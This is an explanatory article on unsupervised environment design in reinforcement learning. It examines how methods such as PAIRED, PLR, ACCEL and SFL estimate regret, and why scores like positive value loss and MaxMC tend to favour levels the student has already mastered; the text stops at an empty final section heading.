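# Regret estimation failures and the limits of unsupervised environment design

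## What is unsupervised environment design, and what does it promise?

Unsupervised environment design (UED) is a family of methods for training artificial agents in simulation. In reinforcement learning, an agent improves by trial and error, and what it learns depends heavily on the environments it practises in. A UED method picks these environments automatically and changes them as the agent improves. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name and the first theory. One of its motivating examples is a robot that picks objects out of a warehouse bin. An engineer can simulate the bin but cannot list every arrangement of objects the robot will meet, and the robot may well fail on awkward arrangements it never practised on.

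Most UED methods use regret to guide training. Regret is the gap between the best possible result in an environment and the result the agent gets. The best possible result is usually unknown, so practical methods estimate it. Much of the dispute about UED concerns which environments are selected using these estimates, and whether training on them works better than training on randomly drawn environments.

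### Reinforcement learning terms

At each time step the agent, here called the *student*, receives an observation, takes an action and collects a numerical reward. Its *policy*, written $\pi$, is the rule that chooses an action based on what it has observed. In practice, a neural network outputs a probability for each action. The *return* of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with each reward multiplied by $\gamma^t$ if it arrives after $t$ steps. The discount factor $\gamma$ is just below 1, so later rewards count for less. In the mazes of Dennis and colleagues, $\gamma$ is 0.995 and the student is rewarded only for reaching the goal. A student that reaches it at step $M$ of an episode limited to $T$ steps receives $1 - 0.9\,M/T$, and a student that never reaches it receives nothing.

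Alongside the policy, the student learns a *value function*, which predicts the return it will get from a given observation onward. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) gives the standard form of the update, which weights each action by its advantage, meaning how much better the action turned out than the value function predicted. The update makes an action more likely if it turned out better than predicted and less likely if it turned out worse. When outcomes always match the prediction, the update is close to zero and the student learns almost nothing. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains the student in most UED experiments, works this way and also limits how far the policy can move in one update.

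Most of the environments are *partially observable*, meaning the student sees only part of the state. In the mazes, it sees a 5-by-5 patch of a 15-by-15 grid of tiles. Two different mazes can look identical from where it stands, so the policy needs to remember earlier observations, which it does with a recurrent network.

### Levels and free parameters

A simulator usually leaves some features open, such as where the walls stand, where the goal lies or how slippery the floor is. Fixing all of them produces a *level*, one fully specified configuration of the environment. Dennis and colleagues formalise this as an underspecified partially observable Markov decision process (UPOMDP), the tuple

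$$\langle A, O, \Theta, S, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{I}, \mathcal{R}, \gamma \rangle .$$

Here $A$, $O$ and $S$ are the sets of actions, observations and states. The function $\mathcal{T}$ gives the probabilities of the next state, $\mathcal{I}$ gives the observation that a state produces, and $\mathcal{R}$ gives the reward. Apart from $\Theta$, the set of free parameters, this is the textbook model of a decision problem with hidden state. Each setting $\theta$ in $\Theta$ defines one level. The original definition lets $\theta$ change at every time step, and Dennis and colleagues use this to push a simulated hopping robot with varying forces. For mazes and race tracks, $\theta$ stays fixed for the whole episode.

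Even small environments have enormous level spaces. The maze grid has 169 free tiles inside its border, and there are roughly $10^{34}$ ways to place a student, a goal and 25 walls on them. A training run visits only a tiny fraction of these layouts, and the *teacher* decides which. The teacher can vary only the free parameters $\Theta$, which a human designer still chooses. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, warn that no choice of levels will prepare a student for deployment if these parameters leave out the variation it will meet there.

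### Random levels, hostile levels and regret

The simplest teacher, *domain randomisation* (DR), draws levels at random from a fixed distribution throughout training, regardless of how the student performs. In some levels, walls block every path from the start to the goal, so every attempt returns zero, the value function learns to predict zero, and the update vanishes. The student already solves other levels every time, and the value function predicts those returns correctly too. Both kinds use up simulation and teach little. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) still gives this waste as the reason for moving away from uniform sampling.

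Another, less visible weakness of DR is that a student maximising its average return can learn a policy that fails completely on some levels. Dennis and colleagues illustrate this with six policies on five levels. A safe policy scores 75 on every level. The other five are specialists, and each scores 100 on four levels and 0 on the remaining one, which differs for each specialist. The specialists average 80 and the safe policy 75, so the student becomes a specialist.

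A teacher could instead look for weaknesses by choosing the levels on which the student's return is lowest. This is minimax training, and it has a degenerate solution in which the teacher builds unsolvable levels, since no other level gives a lower return. When Dennis and colleagues trained a teacher this way, it built mazes with unreachable goals. In the hopping-robot task, they capped the teacher's forces and raised the cap over 300 iterations. At full strength, the teacher drove the student's reward to zero, where it stayed for the rest of training.

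Regret avoids this by comparing the student with what is possible on the same level. Write $U_\theta(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$. Then

$$\text{Regret}_\theta(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} U_\theta(\pi') - U_\theta(\pi).$$

An impossible level has zero regret because the best policy does no better than the student. A mastered level has zero regret because the student already matches the best policy. The *minimax regret* rule picks the policy whose largest regret over all levels is smallest:

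$$\pi_{\text{MMR}} \in \arg\min_{\pi}\; \max_{\theta \in \Theta}\; \text{Regret}_\theta(\pi).$$

Leonard Savage proposed the rule in 1951, long before UED, for decisions in which nobody can assign probabilities to the possible states of the world. Among the six policies above, it selects the safe one, whose regret is 25 on every level, over the specialists, each of which has a regret of 100 on the level it fails.

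### Three levels, three teachers

Suppose a student earns 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, and that only three levels exist.

| Level | Best possible return | Student's expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible (goal walled off) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mastered (solved every time) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Partly solved (solved half the time) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

DR spends a third of its episodes on each level, so two episodes in three teach the student almost nothing. The teacher that minimises return always chooses the impossible level. The teacher that maximises regret chooses the partly solved level until the student succeeds every time, at which point all three regrets are zero.

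A fourth level might be solvable but never yet solved by the student. Its regret is 1, so a regret teacher chooses it over the partly solved level, even though a student that never reaches the goal receives no reward to learn from. Dennis and colleagues argue that a bonus for speed reduces this problem. With the maze reward and a limit of 250 steps, an unsolved maze with a 10-step solution has a regret of 0.96, while one with a 100-step solution has a regret of only 0.64. The teacher therefore starts with the easiest levels the student cannot yet solve and moves to harder ones as the student improves, creating a curriculum without anyone designing it by hand.

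The fourth level also shows the practical difficulty. The student's return there is 0, the same as on the impossible level. Only the best possible returns distinguish the two levels, and in most environments those are unknown.

### The equilibrium promise

Regret turns training into a zero-sum game between two players. The teacher chooses levels and receives the student's regret as its payoff, while the student chooses a policy and receives the negative of that regret. The student can minimise its regret by maximising ordinary reward. The best possible return on a level does not depend on the student, so when the student raises its own return, its regret falls by the same amount.

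A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) notes that every finite game has one, though the players may need to randomise. UED's central promise is that if the teacher and student reach a Nash equilibrium of the regret game, the student's policy is a minimax regret policy. At equilibrium, the teacher plays only levels on which the student's regret is at its maximum, since any other level would give the teacher a lower reward. The student cannot reduce its average regret on that mixture of levels. The minimax theorem for zero-sum games then implies that no other policy has a smaller worst-case regret. This argument does not show that training reaches an equilibrium, and Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that learning with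 several agents may not converge.

Their second result gives the promise its practical appeal. Suppose that every return falls either in a success band, from $S_{\min}$ to $S_{\max}$, or in a failure band below it, from $F_{\min}$ to $F_{\max}$, and that the gap between the bands, $S_{\min} - F_{\max}$, is wider than either band. Suppose also that a single policy succeeds on every level where success is possible. Then a minimax regret policy succeeds on all those levels too.

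The proof bounds the regret of the all-succeeding policy. On solvable levels, its return is below the best possible return by at most the width of the success band, and on unsolvable levels by at most the width of the failure band. Both widths are smaller than the gap between the bands, so its regret is smaller than the gap on every level. A policy that fails a solvable level has regret at least as large as the gap on that level, so it cannot have the smallest maximum regret.

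A reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure satisfies the requirement on the bands, but the maze reward of Dennis and colleagues does not. Success in their mazes can earn anything from 0.1 to almost 1, a band 0.9 wide, while the gap between the slowest success and a failure is only 0.1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a minimax regret policy may well solve every maze, although the theorem does not guarantee it.

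Randomised policies cause a different problem because their expected return can fall between the bands. In the example of six policies, a student that picks one of the five specialists at random before each attempt has an expected return of 80 on every level. Its maximum regret is 20, lower than the safe policy's 25, but it fails one attempt in five. The requirement that a single policy succeed on every level can also fail, when levels that look alike to the student need different actions. Some of the student's regret is then irreducible.

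### Four methods

PAIRED, which Dennis and colleagues introduced with the theory, trains a neural network, the generator, to build levels and uses a second agent, the antagonist, as a stand-in for the unknown best policy. To build a maze, the generator places the student, then the goal, then up to 50 walls. The student and the antagonist each play the maze several times. The generator's reward is the antagonist's best return minus the student's average return, so a maze that neither can solve gives it no reward. All three networks then update, and the cycle repeats. PAIRED's equilibrium guarantee needs the extra assumption that the generator and the antagonist jointly play their best response to the student. In the original tests on two hand-drawn mazes, students trained with PAIRED succeeded in 40 and 18 per cent of trials, and students trained with DR succeeded in none. Jiang, Dennis and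 colleagues later pointed out that the DR baseline had used a smaller wall budget.

*Prioritised Level Replay* (PLR) has no trained generator. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, keep a record of levels the student has already played. Before each episode the method decides at random whether to draw a new level or replay an old one. The student plays the level and trains on it, and the level receives a score based on how far the value function's predictions missed. The probability of replaying a stored level is

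$$P_{\text{replay}} = (1-\rho)\,P_S + \rho\,P_C .$$

The term $P_S$ favours levels with high scores, weighting them by rank. In its simplest setting, three stored levels get weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, or about 55, 27 and 18 per cent of the total. The term $P_C$ favours levels that have gone longest without a replay, because the student has changed since they were scored, and $\rho$ sets the balance between the two terms. "Prioritized Level Replay" presents the score as a measure of learning potential and makes no claim about regret. Compared with uniform sampling, PLR improved results on unseen levels in 10 of the 16 games of Procgen, a benchmark of procedurally generated video games.

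Unlike PLR, robust PLR does not update the student's policy on new random levels. The student plays them only so that they can be scored, and learns only from replayed levels. Jiang and colleagues derived this change in 2021 by treating PLR as a game with two teachers, one that chooses levels to maximise regret and acts with probability $p$, and one that chooses them at random the rest of the time. At equilibrium, the student's worst-case regret is within $2(B^+ - B^-)(1-p)$ of the minimum, where $B^-$ and $B^+$ bound the possible returns. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and $p$ is one half, this bound equals 1, the largest possible regret, so it guarantees nothing. The bound falls to zero if the student does not learn from the random teacher's levels. Because the theory assumes a teacher that maximises regret, Jiang and colleagues also replaced PLR's original score with estimates closer to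 regret. On a car-racing task with half of the episodes replayed, robust PLR beat PLR on unseen tracks with half as many gradient updates.

*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduces ACCEL, which adds evolution to robust PLR. PLR searches for levels at random, which rarely finds a demanding one in a large design space, and it cannot build on the good levels it has found. ACCEL does so by editing them. After the student trains on a replayed level, ACCEL makes a few random changes, such as adding or removing a wall. The student then plays the edited level without learning from it, and ACCEL stores the level if its estimated regret is high enough. This works to the extent that small edits to high-regret levels tend to produce other high-regret levels. On held-out mazes, ACCEL's solve rate, averaged over the middle half of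 the results, was close to 100 per cent, compared with less than 80 per cent for robust PLR. The comparison does not isolate the effect of editing, because ACCEL began with empty rooms while robust PLR drew mazes with 0 to 60 walls.

### The testbeds

Five environments recur in the experiments. The Minigrid mazes are the small grids described above, with a reward only at the goal and a test set that includes mazes drawn by people. In CarRacing, the student drives a lap from pixel images and receives frequent rewards; Jiang and colleagues let the teacher define each track by up to 12 control points and test the student on copies of 20 Formula One circuits. In JaxNav, one or more robots use lidar-like range readings to reach their goals across a cluttered two-dimensional map without collisions. XLand-Minigrid keeps the grid but also varies the goal and the rules for how objects interact, which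 the student has to work out by trial. Craftax is a survival game modelled on Crafter and NetHack, in which the student gathers materials, makes tools and fights its way down through the floors of a generated world.

Minigrid mazes and Craftax differ in how easily a researcher can check a teacher's choices. In a Minigrid maze, a researcher can use a shortest-path search to find whether the goal is reachable and what the best return is, then compare the teacher's estimates with true regret. No comparable method exists for Craftax, so nobody knows how much reward a perfect player would earn in a given world.

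## How is regret estimated when the best policy is unknown?

Regret is the difference between the best possible return on a level and the student's return. A researcher can measure the student's return by running the student on the level many times, which takes extra simulation. The best possible return is unknown, so UED methods replace it with the returns of a second agent, the errors of the student's own value function, or the highest return the student has reached on the level so far, all of which are available during training.

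### Comparing the student with a second agent

PAIRED uses the gap between the antagonist, with policy $\pi_A$, and the student:

$$\text{Gap}_\theta(\pi,\pi_A) = U_\theta(\pi_A) - U_\theta(\pi).$$

The gap equals regret if the antagonist does as well on the level as any policy could, and Dennis and colleagues define it for an antagonist trained to optimality on that level. In practice, PAIRED's antagonist is still learning, and the generator builds new levels for every batch. The gap then underestimates regret by the difference between the best possible return and the antagonist's. If the best possible return is 1, the antagonist averages 0.6 and the student averages 0.5, the gap is 0.1 but the regret is 0.5. Both agents also learn from the same levels, so when one fails a level, the other often fails it too. The gap is then zero, as it would be on an impossible level.

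In practice, PAIRED uses the antagonist's best return over several episodes, which partly corrects the underestimate of regret. An antagonist that succeeds half the time has a 0.94 probability of succeeding at least once in four attempts. The expected gap between its best return and the return of a student that averages 0.5 is then 0.44, close to the regret of 0.5. However, the maximum is too high when luck in the environment decides the result. If a coin toss that no policy can influence decides every attempt, the best possible expected return is 0.5, while the best of several attempts will usually be 1.

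Dennis and colleagues worried that a single antagonist might stop improving and hold back the generator. They tried using a population of agents instead, subtracting the population's average return from its best. They also tried a version that used less compute, with only two agents, the better of which served as antagonist. With both methods, agents learned to solve less complex mazes and transferred less well to new ones than with the original gap. Dennis and colleagues suspect that the generator needs a fixed antagonist to coordinate with.

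### Scoring levels by prediction error

PLR has no antagonist and scores a level from the student's own episode on it. The score starts from the temporal-difference error,

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(o_{t+1}) - V(o_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $V(o_t)$ is the value function's prediction from observation $o_t$. The error is positive when a step turns out better than predicted. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) adds up the errors from step $t$ to the end of the episode at step $T$:

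$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} (\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\,\delta_k .$$

The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much later errors count. A low $\lambda$ relies on the value function's next few predictions and inherits their mistakes, while a high $\lambda$ relies on what actually happened, which varies more from episode to episode. PPO normally computes $A_t$ for its own update, so a score built from it costs almost nothing. Two such scores are in use, the absolute (L1) value loss and the positive value loss (PVL):

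$$\text{L1} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T} |A_t|, \qquad \text{PVL} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T} \max(A_t,\,0).$$

Jiang and colleagues chose the L1 loss for the original PLR. They assumed that a large error in either direction means the student has something to learn, and taking the absolute value stops errors of opposite sign from cancelling. Their argument, the "Value Correction Hypothesis", is that the student's predictions stay inaccurate on levels at the edge of its ability because its results there keep changing. The error stays low on impossible levels, and also on levels far beyond the student's ability until skills from easier levels carry over.

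That argument does not involve the best possible return. In their later work on robust PLR, Jiang and colleagues note that the L1 loss does not generally correspond to regret and may favour policies with highly variable returns. They propose PVL as a closer approximation. They reason that averaging only the positive errors roughly compares the best return achieved with the return predicted. They also call PVL "highly biased", because the outcomes it uses come from the student's current policy, which may be far from the best one. To equal regret, PVL would have to compare the best policy's outcome with the student's true expected return. In *TRACED*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2025) split regret into three parts and argue that PVL covers only the value-estimation error, leaving out the gaps in immediate reward and in future value.

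Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, object that PVL counts prediction errors of the wrong sign. A high PVL means that the student did better than predicted, but a hard level is more likely to produce results worse than predicted, and PVL sets those errors to zero.

### Using the best return so far

Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) removes part of PVL's bias by replacing the current outcome with $R_{\max}$, the highest return the student has achieved on the level at any point in training:

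$$\text{MaxMC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T} \big(R_{\max} - V(o_t)\big).$$

A poor episode does not lower $R_{\max}$, so the estimate of the best possible return no longer depends on the current policy. MaxMC equals regret only if $R_{\max}$ matches the best possible expected return and the value function correctly predicts the student's expected return. The comparison must also be made at the start of the episode, because regret measures return over the whole episode.

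*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) uses a variant without a value function, the max-latest estimator, which subtracts the current policy's average return on the level from $R_{\max}$. This estimator still depends on $R_{\max}$, and the average is less reliable when it comes from fewer episodes.

### A one-decision example

A calculation shows how far these scores can drift from regret. Suppose that the episode ends after the student makes one decision. The student receives 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and the value function predicted $v$, between 0 and 1. The best policy always succeeds on a solvable level, so true regret is $1-p$ there and 0 on an impossible level. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, use $1-p$ as a near-exact regret score in JaxNav, where they can restrict sampling to solvable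 levels.

A success beats the prediction by $1-v$, and a failure falls short of it by $v$. PVL counts only the successes and the L1 loss counts both, so their expected values are

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{PVL}] = p(1-v), \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{L1}] = p(1-v) + (1-p)v .$$

MaxMC is $1-v$ if the student has ever solved the level and $-v$ if it has not.

With an accurate value function, $v = p$. PVL becomes $p(1-p)$, which is the definition of learnability, and the L1 loss becomes $2p(1-p)$, so the two rank levels identically. Both are highest for levels the student solves half the time, whereas regret is highest for solvable levels it never solves. PVL therefore does not measure regret even with a perfect value function, although it may be a useful measure of learnability. On levels the student has solved at least once, MaxMC becomes $1-p$, which is exactly the regret.

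If the student cannot tell the levels apart, the value function gives the same prediction for all of them, roughly the average success rate over the levels it trains on. The table uses a shared prediction of 0.6.

| Level | $p$ | True regret | Learnability | PVL | L1 loss | MaxMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Solvable, never solved | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
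| Solved half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Mastered | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

PVL now rises linearly with the success rate and ranks the mastered level first, although the student has nothing left to learn there. If PLR stored only the three solvable levels and weighted each by the inverse of its rank, the mastered level would receive about 55 per cent of score-based replays.

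The L1 loss ranks the never-solved level first, tied with the impossible one, but this order depends on the shared prediction $v$. The expected L1 loss is $v + p(1-2v)$, which falls with the success rate $p$ when $v$ is above one half and rises with it when $v$ is below. At $v = 0.3$, the mastered level would score 0.7 and the never-solved level 0.3. The L1 ranking would therefore switch from favouring mastered levels to favouring unsolved ones as a student's average success rate rose past one half.

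MaxMC gives the half-solved and mastered levels the same score, because with a shared prediction it only registers whether the student has ever succeeded.

The L1 loss would equal the regret, $1-p$, on every solvable level if the value function predicted the best possible return ($v = 1$), but PPO trains it to predict the student's own return. PVL never exceeds $p$, so it cannot equal the regret on any solvable level with $p$ below one half, whatever the value function predicts.

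### Errors in the value function

Real value functions fall between these two cases, since they can distinguish some levels and not others. Writing the prediction as $v = p + e$, where $e$ is its error on a given level, separates what each score measures from the noise that the value function adds:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{PVL}] = p(1-p) - pe,$$

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{L1}] = 2p(1-p) + (1-2p)e,$$

$$\text{MaxMC} = (1-p) - e \quad \text{on levels solved at least once.}$$

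A given error in the value function distorts PVL most on levels the student has mastered. If the value function predicts 0.7 on a level that the student always solves, PVL is 0.3, which is higher than the 0.25 for an accurately predicted level that the student solves half the time. The L1 loss is most sensitive to errors when $p$ is near 0 or 1 and is unaffected by them at $p = 0.5$. An error changes MaxMC by its full size on every level. When the prediction is too high, PVL and MaxMC both fall, so levels on which the student does worse than predicted lose priority.

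Rutherford and colleagues suspect that partial observability is the main source of such errors, which would explain why MaxMC showed no correlation with learnability in their measurements. In JaxNav, the lidar reaches 6 metres on a map 11 metres square, and walls block much of that range. The robot knows the direction of the goal but not whether the way there is open, so the first predictions on an easy map and a hard one may be similar.

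It would also help explain why the Value Correction Hypothesis looked more plausible in the original PLR's Procgen experiments, where it began. The student trained for 25 million steps on 200 levels per game, so the value function was trained on the same levels repeatedly and could learn to predict returns on each. A teacher that draws from about $10^{34}$ mazes often has to score a layout the student has never seen.

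Chance adds further noise because PLR scores a level from its latest episode alone. With a prediction of 0.6, a level the agent solves half the time gets a PVL of 0.4 after a success and 0 after a failure. Its score after any one episode is therefore the same as that of either the mastered level or the never-solved one.

### What longer episodes change

In an episode with many steps, each score is an average over the steps, and the prediction changes as the student sees more of the level. With $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ both equal to 1, the errors in $A_t$ add up to the final return minus $V(o_t)$, so the one-decision formulas hold at every step with that step's prediction. If the prediction on a mastered maze rises evenly from 0.6 to 1 as the goal comes into view, PVL is 0.2 instead of 0.4. The score falls less on levels whose outcome stays uncertain until late. The bias towards mastered levels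 may therefore be weaker in long episodes than in the table, though averaging doesn't guarantee that it disappears.

With $\lambda$ below 1, even a failed episode can have a positive PVL. The prediction may rise when the student enters a promising corridor and fall much later, when time runs short. Rutherford and colleagues use $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, so an error 11 steps ahead counts about half as much as an immediate one. The early rise can then outweigh the later fall, so an impossible level can score above zero.

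MaxMC can overestimate regret because of discounting. Cho and colleagues describe $R_{\max}$ as an undiscounted return, while the value function predicts a discounted one. With the maze reward of Dennis and colleagues, $\gamma = 0.995$ and a limit of 250 steps, a student that has mastered a maze with a 100-step route gets a return of 0.64. An accurate value function predicts only 0.39 at the start because the reward is 100 steps away. Averaged over the episode, the MaxMC score is about 0.14, although the regret is zero if no shorter route exists. For a mastered maze with a 10-step route, the score is about 0.03. MaxMC therefore scores long mazes higher than short ones even after the student has mastered both.

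Frequent rewards distort MaxMC more. $R_{\max}$ covers the whole episode, but $V(o_t)$ covers only the reward still to come. Suppose a perfect lap of a race track earns 1 in total, spread evenly over the lap. An accurate prediction falls from 1 to 0 as the car goes round, so MaxMC averages 0.5 even on a track the student has mastered. Mead and colleagues therefore restrict MaxMC to environments that give their reward at the final step. Jiang and colleagues had avoided the problem in CarRacing by subtracting only the prediction at the start, $V(o_0)$, from $R_{\max}$. JaxNav lies in between, because the robot earns 4 at the goal and loses 4 in a collision but also receives small rewards and penalties along the way.

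### Solvable levels that the student has never solved

Changing the value function would not fix MaxMC's largest error. When only success is rewarded, $R_{\max}$ stays at 0 until the student solves the level, whether or not a solution exists. An accurate value function also predicts 0, so MaxMC is 0 even though the true regret on a solvable level is 1. The max-latest estimator is also 0. In the one-decision case, PVL is 0 too, because without a success there is no positive error to count.

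This limitation also keeps impossible levels out of the curriculum, because the estimates favour levels the student has shown to be solvable. Mead and colleagues argue that in practice this preference becomes one for levels with a high success rate.

Giving each level few attempts makes the problem worse. If the student solves a level once in a hundred attempts, it has an 82 per cent chance of failing twenty times in a row, and Robust PLR usually gives a new level far fewer than twenty attempts. The student plays the level once, and if the level's score is too low to displace another in a full buffer, the teacher discards it. The teacher would discard nearly all levels of this kind after one failure, although their regret is 0.99.

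Abdel Sadek and colleagues observed a related failure in a grid world called Keys and Chests, where a mouse collects keys and earns its reward by opening chests. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is a good habit. Rare levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so the same habit wastes time. A regret teacher should select these rare levels, but with so few chests the mouse seldom achieves a high return on them by chance, and $R_{\max}$ stays too low. ACCEL with the max-latest estimator did worse than DR. Abdel Sadek and colleagues then replaced $R_{\max}$ with the exact best return, which a graph algorithm can compute in this environment, and left the student's average return in the estimate unchanged. ACCEL then trained students that handled the rare levels well, even when only one training level in 100,000 was of that kind.

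## Which levels do the regret estimates actually select?

Which levels score highest under PVL, MaxMC and the L1 loss in practice depends on the errors of a real value function, so it can't be determined from the formulas alone. After the established UED methods failed to beat DR in the multi-robot version of JaxNav, Rutherford and colleagues measured whether high scores go to levels with high learnability, $p(1-p)$, which are those the student solves sometimes but not always.

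### Scores and success rates in JaxNav

They used the student from their best PLR run with MaxMC on single-robot JaxNav. They ran it on random levels and collected 2,500 of them, 250 from each tenth of the success-rate range. They then reran the student on these levels, for 512 steps in each of ten parallel copies, and plotted the average scores against success rate.

Both scores rose with the student's success, with a Pearson correlation (on a scale from −1 to 1) of 0.61 for MaxMC and 0.51 for PVL. With 2,500 levels, chance could not plausibly produce either figure. On their project page, Rutherford and colleagues also say that both scores are highest when the student solves a level perfectly.

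For comparison, learnability would have a correlation close to zero on the same evenly spread levels, because it rises until the student solves half its attempts and then falls symmetrically. True regret, counting only whether the robot reaches the goal, would have a correlation of −1 if every level were solvable. Some of the levels the student never solved were probably impossible and so had zero regret. But even if all 250 levels in the lowest tenth were impossible, the correlation would be about −0.46. Both estimates therefore moved in the opposite direction to regret.

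The relationship between success rate and score is loose, however. A linear fit to success rate accounts for 37 per cent of the variation in MaxMC and 26 per cent in PVL, so levels with the same success rate often received very different scores. MaxMC did not correlate with learnability, and PVL correlated only weakly, with so much scatter that mastered levels ranked alongside partly solved ones.

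Rutherford and colleagues found the same trends for both scores when they replaced success rate with average reward, which follows it closely in JaxNav. They also plotted the L1 loss but drew no separate conclusion about it. In the one-decision example, the L1 loss could rise or fall as the success rate increased, depending on the prediction.

Their explanation, that the value estimates are poor, remains a hypothesis because they did not compare the value function's predictions with the returns the student later received. MaxMC could also rise with success when the predictions are accurate, because $R_{\max}$ is too low on levels with too few attempts, as Mead and colleagues point out.

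Discounting could add to the effect because it raises MaxMC on mastered levels with long routes. If $R_{\max}$ is undiscounted, a mastered JaxNav level with a 100-step route scores about 1.5 even with perfect value predictions, ignoring the small rewards and penalties along the way, while a level the student never solves scores 0 or less. Better value estimates alone might therefore not remove the correlation.

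### What the level buffers contained

Random levels are not evenly spread over success rates, so the correlations do not directly show which levels a teacher would store. Rutherford and colleagues also recorded the contents of the level buffers, averaged over training and three seeds. For comparison, they reported the same measurements for their own method, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), which tests the student on many random levels and keeps those with the highest learnability.

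| Levels | Mean learnability | Mean success rate | Median success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLR buffer, PVL | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| PLR buffer, MaxMC | 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| ACCEL buffer, PVL | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| ACCEL buffer, MaxMC | 0.01 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| All random levels tested by SFL | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Levels selected by SFL | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

Learnability cannot exceed 0.25, so a buffer would have a mean of 0.01 if the student solved 4 per cent of its levels half the time and always or never solved the rest. The random levels tested by SFL also have a mean of 0.01. PLR and ACCEL thus stored partly solved levels about as rarely as random sampling would have, although the comparison is rough because each method trained a different student.

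The scores shifted the mix towards easier levels. The mean success rate was 0.69 among the random levels and between 0.84 and 0.97 in the buffers, so the teachers discarded many levels that the student never solved and kept mastered ones instead. But a mean success rate of 0.85 with almost no learnability implies that the student still nearly always failed about 15 per cent of the levels in the PLR buffers. Some of these levels probably date from early training, when the student failed more often. In JaxNav, however, PLR's buffer contained considerably fewer solvable levels than SFL's, so some impossible levels must have scored well enough to stay.

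Partly solved levels are so scarce that they are hard to pick out with a noisy score. A set of 1,000 levels, of which the student always solves 670, solves 40 half the time and never solves 290, has the same mean success rate and learnability as the random levels in the table. If a score admitted half of the partly solved levels, a tenth of the mastered ones and none of the unsolved ones, the buffer would hold 20 partly solved levels and 67 mastered ones, even though the score favours partly solved levels five to one. The buffer's mean learnability would be nearly 0.06, so the real scores were less selective than this.

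The 50 levels in the buffer with the highest PVL or MaxMC scores also had very low average learnability, and Rutherford and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between these scores and the learnability of the stored levels.

Out-of-date scores may explain part of this. A stored level keeps its score until the student plays it again, so some levels that are now mastered may have been only partly solved when they entered the buffer. In JaxNav, PLR's buffer held up to 1,000 levels and ACCEL's up to 8,000, while SFL rebuilt a buffer of 100 levels every 50 updates. The correlation study avoids this problem because it computed new scores for every level with the same student.

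Simple measures of difficulty would not have identified the mastered levels. In JaxNav, the levels in PLR's and SFL's buffers had similar numbers of walls and similar shortest paths. ACCEL's edits tended to add many walls, but the resulting maps required little complicated manoeuvring, whereas the robot had to turn many corners in SFL's maps. In XLand-Minigrid, PLR began with about as many rules per task as DR and drifted towards easier tasks. SFL chose tasks with well below the average number of rules throughout and still trained the better student, so tasks with few rules can evidently still be useful for training.

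### Exchanging the scores

A buffer full of mastered levels wastes simulation, but this alone does not show that the score limits PLR and ACCEL. Rutherford and colleagues tested this on single-robot JaxNav and Minigrid by exchanging scores between methods. PLR and ACCEL improved when learnability replaced MaxMC, and SFL got worse when PVL replaced learnability, whether its buffer held 100 levels or 1,000. They conclude that the score is the main limitation of current UED methods.

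Using learnability as the score in PLR also gives the teacher better information, because estimating a success rate takes several attempts at each level, while PLR normally scores a level from one episode. Using PVL in SFL is a cleaner test, because SFL still searches the same number of random levels and only the ranking changes. The score clearly matters in these two environments, but it does not explain the whole difference between the methods, since SFL with learnability also outperformed PLR and ACCEL with learnability.

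Rutherford and colleagues also tested SFL with other scoring functions, all of which give zero to levels the student always or never solves. One rises with the success rate, so it favors levels the student usually solves, similar to the bias they had found in PVL and MaxMC. It did much worse than learnability on JaxNav but came closer to learnability than any other alternative on XLand-Minigrid, so the harm from this preference depends on the environment. A flat score, which treats all levels the student sometimes solves alike, still beat the UED baselines in both environments. Much of SFL's advantage may therefore come from leaving out levels the student always or never solves.

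### An oracle for regret

If the estimates are at fault, a teacher with near-exact regret should do well. Rutherford and colleagues built one for single-robot JaxNav by running SFL's procedure with the score $1-p$ and drawing only solvable levels. They tested the students on hand-designed maps and by conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average success on the α per cent of solvable levels where each policy does worst. This teacher was the only method to match SFL on both tests.

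The same score performed poorly when the teacher drew from all levels. The formula gives impossible levels the highest possible score, 1, so the teacher prioritised them. The only difference between the two cases was whether someone had removed the impossible levels beforehand. In JaxNav, then, regret works well as a training signal, but it can't be calculated from the success rate alone.

The oracle also gives top priority to solvable levels that the student has never solved. JaxNav may be a favourable setting for prioritising these levels, because its small rewards along the way let the robot learn something from a failed attempt. In XLand-Minigrid, a score that is close to regret but set to zero on never-solved levels did noticeably worse than learnability, although the two performed similarly on JaxNav.

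### Checks in other environments

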